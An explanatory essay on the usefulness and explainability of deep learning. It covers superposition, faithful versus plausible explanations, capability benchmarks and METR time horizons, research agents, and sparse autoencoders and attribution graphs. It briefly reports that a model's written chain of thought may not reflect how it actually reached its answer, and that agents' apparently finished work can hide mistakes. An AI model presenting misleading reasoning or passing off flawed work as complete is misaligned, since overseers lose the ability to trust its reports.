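# Can deep learning systems be both highly useful and highly explainable?

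## What do "useful" and "explainable" mean here?

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing rules by hand. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, an engineer sets up a large, flexible mathematical formula, feeds it labelled pictures, and lets an automatic procedure adjust the numbers in the formula until its answers match the labels. Face recognition, machine translation and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT (which write text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time) are all made this way. Their makers can print out every number in the formula, but in most cases they still cannot say why the system gave one answer rather than another.

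Critics have long complained that most deep learning is unexplainable and that most of it is not useful enough for hard tasks. Either claim could be true without the other. Many people add that the two goals compete, so making a system easier to explain makes it worse at its job. This fits poorly with the claim about usefulness, because people who see such a tradeoff usually assume that deep learning performs well but can't be explained. Assessing these claims requires definitions of "useful" and "explainable".

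### How a network learns, and why the result is hard to read

A neural network is a mathematical function. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler write any model as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, which are the numbers set during training. They see Newton's law of gravity and a neural network as the same sort of thing, differing mainly in size. Newton's law has one constant to measure, while a large language model has billions of parameters.

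Most of those numbers are weights. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and a "deep" network has many layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on, often after replacing a negative sum with zero (a step called ReLU). Its output is called its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

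Training starts from random weights. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one and computes an error score called the loss. It then uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves every weight a tiny step that way. It repeats this a vast number of times. People choose the network's layout, the examples and the definition of the loss, but not the weights, and nothing in the ordinary procedure rewards arranging the weights in a way a person could follow.

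A complete record of a network's computation therefore helps less than one would expect. A network with a billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications to produce one word. A person doing one multiplication a second would finish in a little over thirty years. They would then know the output, which the computer had already produced, but they would have no shorter explanation of it and would not know what the network would do with a different sentence.

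A natural next step is to ask what each neuron responds to. In an ideal image classifier, one neuron would fire for dog snouts and another for the colour red. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in the models they studied behave like this, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. They look instead for features, which are patterns of activity across neurons that stand for something, such as "this text is inside a quotation". A network can hold more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

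In a small invented example, a single neuron represents two features, "inside a quotation" (strength q) and "about chemistry" (strength c). Quotations raise its value and chemistry lowers it, so the value is h = q − c. The next layer reads q as h when h is positive, and c as −h when h is negative. A quotation of strength 0.8 with no chemistry gives h = 0.8, and the next layer correctly reads q as 0.8 and c as 0. A quotation from a chemistry textbook, with both strengths at 0.8, gives h = 0, so the next layer misses both features. But if each feature appears independently in one text out of twenty, both appear together in only one out of 400, so the network can represent two features with one neuron and rarely make this mistake. Anyone studying the neuron finds that it responds to two unrelated things, quotations and chemistry.

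Elhage and colleagues' experiment had the same structure. They trained very small networks to compress a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then reconstruct it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W holds the weights and b is an adjustable offset. The loss was the squared error, weighted by feature importance. Given five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were nearly always present represented only the two most important. When the features were sparse, meaning seldom present, it represented more of them, with some interference between them. Opposite pairs, as in the quotation-and-chemistry case, were the first arrangement to appear as the features became rarer. Superposition never appeared without the ReLU step, because the network then had no way to filter out the interference.

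These results come from tiny networks on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. A later research note on the Alignment Forum, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, points out that a neuron can respond to several unrelated things without any superposition, for instance when there are no more features than neurons but the features don't line up with individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activity as a few active features out of many. Researchers may have given up on single neurons too early, though someone still has to work out what each one does.

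### Useful

A system is useful if it can do a task that people want done, and how useful it is depends on how often and how reliably it succeeds. Systems with the same success rate can differ in reliability. For example, if two systems each succeed 90% of the time, one may always fail on the same 10% of problems, so its owner learns when not to use it, while the other fails at random.

The words "that people want done" matter because a model can score well on the wrong task. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts the case of a model that learned to predict which patients would die of pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the records, because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to treat first would have denied asthmatic patients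 the treatment that had lowered their risk.

### Explainable

A system is explainable to the extent that someone can explain its outputs in a way that is faithful, understandable to a person, and predictive. A faithful explanation describes the computation the system actually performed, and a predictive one is good enough to predict what the system will do in new cases. A lot of confusion in this area comes from testing an explanation for one of these properties and then claiming it has the others.

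The clerk's thirty years of multiplication is a perfectly faithful account that nobody can follow. Explanations that are easy to follow but unfaithful are more common and do more damage. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It shows how much the two can differ with a made-up system that highlights words in a text to "explain" its decisions. The system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and they do better at their task, even though the highlights don't show how the system decided.

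Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore doesn't test its faithfulness, because they would already need to understand the model to judge that. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss more mechanical checks. One is to delete the words an explanation marks as important and see whether the model's decision changes, then delete the unimportant words instead and see whether the decision stays the same.

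An account of a model can predict its outputs well and still be false. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses the models that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin has worked with, both correlate with race, so a second model could imitate the first fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". A defendant would easily understand this rule, and it would match most of the outputs, but it would misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, when it built an imitation that depended on race and concluded that the original did too. COMPAS is proprietary,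 so outsiders cannot inspect it. Faithfulness matters even to someone who only cares about prediction, because the false rule would stop working in a town where race and criminal record were not correlated, and its past accuracy would not reveal this in advance.

Other explanations are true but incomplete, and let us predict very little. A saliency map colours the parts of a picture that most affected a classifier's output. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. A viewer learns which part of the picture mattered, but not how the network used it, let alone how it would classify the next photograph. Researchers use a method called forward simulation to test directly whether an explanation helps people predict a model's output. They show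 people an input and the explanation, hide the model, and ask them to guess its decision.

All three are matters of degree. An explanation short enough to follow leaves things out, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg think the field will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of input. That seems right, but partial faithfulness is not always enough. Rudin observes that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader doesn't know which one. A "highly explainable" system therefore has to provide good explanations for a large share of its outputs, along with some way to tell when an explanation can't be relied on.

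### What would count as an account

Lipton's paper remains the standard guide to the different things people mean when they call a model readable. His strictest sense is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A weaker sense is decomposability, which means that each part of the model makes sense by itself. For example, a decision tree, which asks a chain of yes-or-no questions, might have a branch labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". He also lists algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. One can prove that training a simple linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, arrives at a single best answer, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.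 *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models this way, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that they stay simulatable.

A single model can be explainable in one of these senses but not another. A decision tree twenty questions deep can have over a million endpoints, too many for anyone to survey, yet tracing any one answer takes only twenty questions. A linear model can have readable parts that are misleading. Lipton notes that the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model's inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. He concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently readable, and that a very large one can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. He adds that linear models often need elaborately processed inputs to perform as well as deep ones, and their parts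 then no longer mean anything to a reader.

No person can simulate a network of the size now in use, which leaves two ways to explain one. Researchers can produce a post-hoc explanation of a finished model that wasn't trained to be explainable, using methods such as saliency maps or the imitation models Rudin discusses. This leaves the model unchanged, so it does not reduce performance, but Lipton worries that people who tune an explanation to satisfy an audience will end up with one that is plausible and misleading. The other approach is explainability by design, in which builders train the model under a constraint meant to make its workings readable. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions require this approach because a readable model provides its own faithful explanation.

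Jacovi and Goldberg reply that calling a system "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any other. Their example is attention, the part of a language model that weights some words of the input more heavily than others. Many researchers treated those weights as a ready-made explanation until several papers cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model decides. The same caution applies to chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, because it reads like an explanation even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached that answer.

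The sources use "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. Rudin uses "interpretable" for models that are readable by design and "explainable" for black boxes with a post-hoc account attached. Jacovi and Goldberg use the two words interchangeably. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting it to known science. The definition above, a true account that a person can follow and use to make predictions, applies however the account is produced.

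### Where the picture of a trade-off comes from

The best-known picture of a trade-off between usefulness and explainability comes from the Explainable AI programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA drew up the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). According to its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), early AI systems worked by logical inference on symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and broke easily in the real world. The machine-learning systems that replaced them worked better but were harder to read. The call described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end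 and decision trees at the explainable end.

The chart appeared a day after the call, in Gunning's (2016) *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders. It plots some fifteen techniques by prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal one, without units or measurements. The horizontal axis is marked "notional" in brackets, and Rudin, who thinks the trade-off is largely a myth, complains that no data went into the figure. When Gunning and Aha reprinted the graph in 2019, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, they labelled the axis "Explainability" and put "notional" in the running text instead, so a reader who copied only the figure would lose that qualification.

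The chart is therefore not evidence that explainability reduces accuracy, though it may be a fair record of what well-informed people believed in 2016. A deeper fault than the missing numbers is that it gives each technique one fixed place. If Lipton is right, no such place exists, because "decision trees" covers both a model that fits on an index card and one with a million endpoints. Filling in the horizontal axis would also have required experiments with people, which the programme did plan. Its list of measures included users' ratings of clarity, their performance on a task with the system's help, and whether they could predict what the system would do next.

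DARPA used the chart in asking for methods that would make high-performing models more explainable. The agency had written only that the best performers are "often" the least explainable. It suggested changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, developing other kinds of model with a more readable structure, and inferring an approximate, readable model from the behaviour of any black box. In slides from November 2017, Gunning marked "Today" and "Tomorrow" on the same axes to show the aim of more explanation at a high level of performance.

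### The frontier

An invented example makes that aim precise. Three models attempt the same tasks, and testers record the percentage of tasks each model succeeds on and the percentage of its outputs that someone can explain. An explanation counts only if it is faithful, a person can follow it, and it predicts new cases. Model A succeeds on 90% of the tasks, and someone can explain 10% of its outputs. Model B's figures are 85% and 60%, and Model C's are 80% and 50%.

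On these two counts nobody has a reason to pick C, because B does better on both. Between A and B the numbers alone do not decide. A completes five more tasks in every hundred, B comes with fifty more explained outputs in every hundred, and a hospital might well choose differently from a company that translates menus. The frontier is the set of systems that no other system beats in this way, where beating means doing at least as well on both measures and better on one. Here it consists of A and B. (A "frontier model", in the usual phrase, is something else: one of the most capable models of the day.)

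No system in the example is the best on both measures, so "maximising both" means finding a method that moves the frontier outwards. A new model D with 90% and 60% would do this, and would leave no reason on these measures to use either A or B. Converting A into something like B trades one measure for the other, which may be sensible but does not move the frontier. Raising C to B's level would improve C but also leave the frontier where it was. All three kinds of result appear in research papers as better explainability, so it is worth checking which systems a new method was compared with.

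Such numbers can easily mislead. If the testers accept any explanation that sounds right, A's explainability score can go from 10% to 100% in an afternoon, because someone can attach a language model that writes a plausible reason for every output. The frontier would appear to move, but nobody would understand A any better. Easy tasks can also make readable systems look more capable than they are. When a ten-question decision tree and an enormous network both score 99%, explainability seems to require no loss of usefulness, but we can't infer anything from this about tasks that only the network can do.

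## Is deep learning still not useful enough for hard tasks?

The complaint that deep learning isn't good enough for hard tasks was easy to defend in the early 2020s. The best-known case for it was *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus by Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur. He wrote that deep learning is at its best "when all we need are rough-ready results". Missing a picture of a rabbit does little harm in automatic photo tagging, but a single error in radiology or driving can kill someone. Marcus expected the worst trouble with outliers, which are inputs that differ a lot from the training examples. A Tesla in self-driving mode failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road, and the driver had to take over. Language models made odder mistakes. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's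 best-known language model, a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead."

The popular remedy was to build bigger models and train them on more data, because researchers at OpenAI had found in 2020 that this steadily improved how well a model predicts text. Marcus replied that predicting text is not the same as understanding it, that nothing guaranteed the trend would last, and that larger models were already showing weaker gains in truthfulness and common sense. His best evidence was a competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, so players can't memorise it. In late 2021, a program that used explicit rules to manipulate symbols, and no deep learning, beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus wanted hybrids of the two, partly because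 he thought they would also be easier to inspect.

*Thoughts on AGI safety from the top*, an essay from about the same time on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI-safety researchers), doubted that the algorithms of the day would scale up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more competent than humans at any task humans can perform. The author argued that even a language model that predicted all existing text as well as possible would fall far short, because a perfect imitator of everything written by 1800 could not have discovered quantum mechanics. The author also doubted that networks in which information flows mostly from input to output allow enough different patterns of flow to solve every task, but held all these opinions weakly.

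Marcus worried mostly about reliability, while the Alignment Forum author worried about a limit on what deep learning could do. High scores on very hard tests are good evidence against a low limit, but much weaker evidence of reliability.

### Tests that were meant to last

FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, kept the problems unpublished so that models couldn't have seen the answers during training. When Epoch AI introduced the test in late 2024, the best model solved about 2% of the problems, according to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*. The mathematician Terence Tao said at the time that the hardest ones would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". A little over a month later, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved 25%.

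Epoch later added Tier 4, a harder set of research-level problems. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. These scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the rest.

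A mathematician could object that these problems have definite answers and resemble the mathematics in textbooks and papers. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the NetHack competition that impressed Marcus. It consists of small, abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that people can solve all the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%.

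Reports of that result often gave a higher figure, 99.9%, which came from different software around the model. A model can't play a game by itself, so testers use a harness, a program that shows it the state of the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many articles, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported how much GPT-5.6 Sol gained from retained reasoning and compression in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

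The lower figure is the fair one for comparing models, and it still rose dramatically, from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. But the 99.9% counts for someone who wants a task done, because they care about the whole system, including the harness. That system is less explainable, since the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden from ARC Prize too.

Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many moves the median successful player needed on each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels. This counts against Marcus's view that deep learning struggles with novelty, but the way Astra played seems to support his argument that new situations call for symbols and explicit rules. It reduced each game to a private algebraic shorthand, with lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of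 changes. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote small programs to find paths and predict guards' movements, then checked their predictions against the game. Marcus seems to have been wrong about where the rules would come from, because here the model wrote them itself.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the organisation says they don't represent the complexity or open-endedness of the real world.

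### How long a task can be

A percentage on a test is hard to relate to ordinary work, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

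P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the model can do. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and METR finds that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

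GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it added to the chart in May 2026, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon grew at least 270-fold in a little over three years.

The individual estimates are uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR expanded its task set in January 2026, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Still, these errors are far too small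 to account for the increase from three minutes to two working days. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought this much too conservative.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones for an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The report is third-hand here, but it fits the earlier trend.

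The Alignment Forum post may have been right that the algorithms of 2020 had a ceiling, but deep learning has changed since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Each word a model writes becomes part of its next input, so information can pass through the network thousands of times before an answer appears. Companies also now use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, so models no longer learn only by imitating text. These changes weaken the argument about quantum mechanics but don't refute it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, but proving a known conjecture is easier than noticing that physics needs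 a new theory.

### Half the time is not very often

A 50% success rate is too low for most work, and the horizon shrinks quickly at higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview off METR's chart as 4 hours. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, the formula above fits both numbers with β = 1. The same curve would then reach 99% success only for tasks of about ten minutes. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, and METR says that measuring it would take many more short tasks than it has. Still, the estimate shows why a 50% horizon of 16 hours doesn't justify leaving a model unsupervised for that long.

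Only some of the failures are predictable. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with complete instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they succeed substantially less often when judges assess the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

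Naam thinks this gap is enormous. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is rough, because METR had not measured the models in question. Naam had to base his projections on a general capability score, and he had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous assignments and broken tools. METR also times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the specific field might be up to ten times faster. Even with the full factor of ten, a three- or fourfold gap remains, so I trust the direction of his result more than its size.

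### Research without supervision

AI research is a good test of usefulness on hard tasks because AI companies have strong reasons to automate it and have begun to publish their results. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents (models that can run programs and work through many steps) completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

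Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They managed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. An agent that fails openly wastes some time and money, but work that only looks finished is worse. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. More than half of the successful runs on four-to-eight-hour tasks also needed at least one human intervention, according to OpenAI's September figures as reported by the Ukrainian news site Irtafax (2026).

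OpenAI's researchers still value these agents highly. When they were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A tool that fails more than half of its longer assignments can be worth that much if someone competent is there to catch the failures.

The weakest results come from work that requires judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind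 two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This is only two cases, though a second model had a similar outcome on one of them.

A likely reason is the training method. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure, which is easy for a proof or a program but hard for a research direction that may take a year to show results. People still supply most of the research directions at OpenAI. Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, reported that researchers there credited humans with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had identified key insights. Another had no confidence that the human advantage would last long.

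AI may already matter a great deal even when it only assists people. After examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, used mostly to assist human researchers. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

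### What is left of the claim

Deep learning is now useful enough for many hard tasks. It solves research-level mathematics problems, learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need, and completes software tasks that would take a professional days. How hard a task is for people does not predict very well whether deep learning will fail at it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls current models "jagged" because they reach expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at other tasks that most people find simple.

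But deep learning is not yet reliable enough to do long or consequential work unsupervised when nobody can easily check the result. This narrower claim is close to what Marcus said about stakes. Being able to check a result can partly replace an explanation. A mathematician can verify a proof and a programmer can run tests without knowing how the model produced the work. Someone who receives a research plan or a medical judgement has no such test, so a true account of how the model arrived at it would be much more useful to them.

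## How much of a finished model can anyone explain today?

For most models, any explanation of how they arrived at a research plan or a medical judgement would have to be worked out after the fact. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations in a network's internal workings. In their book-length survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

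In the best-developed method, researchers break the model's activity into features and label them. They then build a readable substitute for parts of the model, trace how the substitute produced one answer, and alter the original model to check the trace.

### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. Its encoder takes the model's activations x at some point in the network and turns them into a list of feature strengths z, usually much longer than x. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from that list. In the standard version,

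z = ReLU(W_enc x + b) and x′ = W_dec z + b′,

and training minimises

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The squared difference is the reconstruction error, which is small when the features preserve what was in the activations. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which is small when few features are active. The number λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity.

The neuron from earlier that represents both quotations and chemistry, with h = q − c, shows what each part does. An autoencoder can give it two features, ReLU(h) for quotations and ReLU(−h) for chemistry, and rebuild h by subtracting the second from the first. A quotation of strength 0.8 then gives feature strengths of 0.8 and 0. Strengths of 1.8 and 1 would rebuild h equally well, but they add up to 2.8 instead of 0.8, so the penalty rules them out. The penalty also distorts the result. With λ = 0.1 and the decoder held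 fixed, the loss is lowest when the quotation feature's strength is 0.75, because the small error adds less to the loss than the lower penalty removes. The autoencoder also can't recover anything the network has lost. For example, the quotation from a chemistry textbook gives h = 0, so both features stay at zero.

Training produces features without names. To label one, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and look at which words it makes the model more likely to write. Their labels are often wrong. In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues checked some of their labels on two-digit addition, where they could plot a feature's response to all 10,000 possible sums. They had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expect labels to be much less reliable for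 behaviors such as refusal, which takes so many forms that nobody can list all the cases.

### Building a readable substitute

A list of active features doesn't show how the model computed one from another. Language models contain attention layers, which move information between words, and layers called MLPs, which use ordinary neurons to process the information at each word. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of every MLP from there on. The loss again has two parts:

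L = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖Wᵢ‖aᵢ).

Here y is an MLP's true output, ŷ is the transcoder's version, aᵢ is the strength of feature i, Wᵢ contains its output weights and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature adds little more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, and the total penalty is close to a count of the active features.

The team trained these substitutes for a small 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active at a time, and an error of 21.7%.

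These errors accumulate from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's in only half of the test cases. The test left out cases where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text. Even so, the unaided substitute is not an acceptable description of the whole model.

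To study a single prompt, the team therefore adds an error term at each layer, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there, and copies the attention patterns from the original model. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, call matching outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and matching internal steps "explanatory faithfulness". They argue that current mechanistic methods only approximate faithfulness, without guaranteeing it.

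### Tracing one answer

Once the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, input words and error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = a × w,

where a is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 3. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows, traced back from one output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the points and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

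Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated a group labelled "say a capital". Both groups then activated "say Austin" features. The graph also showed some shortcut reasoning that skipped the "Texas" step.

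The graph describes the substitute, so the team checked it against Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the original prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

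This comes close to a good explanation in the sense used here. A person can follow it, it describes steps that Haiku actually took, and it correctly predicted what would happen in a situation nobody had tried. The team chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results. But the interventions were crude. To suppress a feature, the team set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, and when they swapped in places that weren't US states, they sometimes needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

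The predictions were less exact in a second case. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route in the graph estimates the size of the answer and another computes its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", and Haiku confidently answered 98. This looks as though the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from adding 6 and 6, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly showed a separate route for the last digit, but it didn't show the rule in enough detail to predict that digit.

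### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This rough figure is based on their own judgement of prompts they chose. The published examples all come from the successful quarter, and the team says that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many of the failures come from copying the attention patterns, because the graph then can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. In one example, Haiku was asked which year World War II ended, given three lettered options, and correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the correct option, but it didn't show the more interesting step, how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

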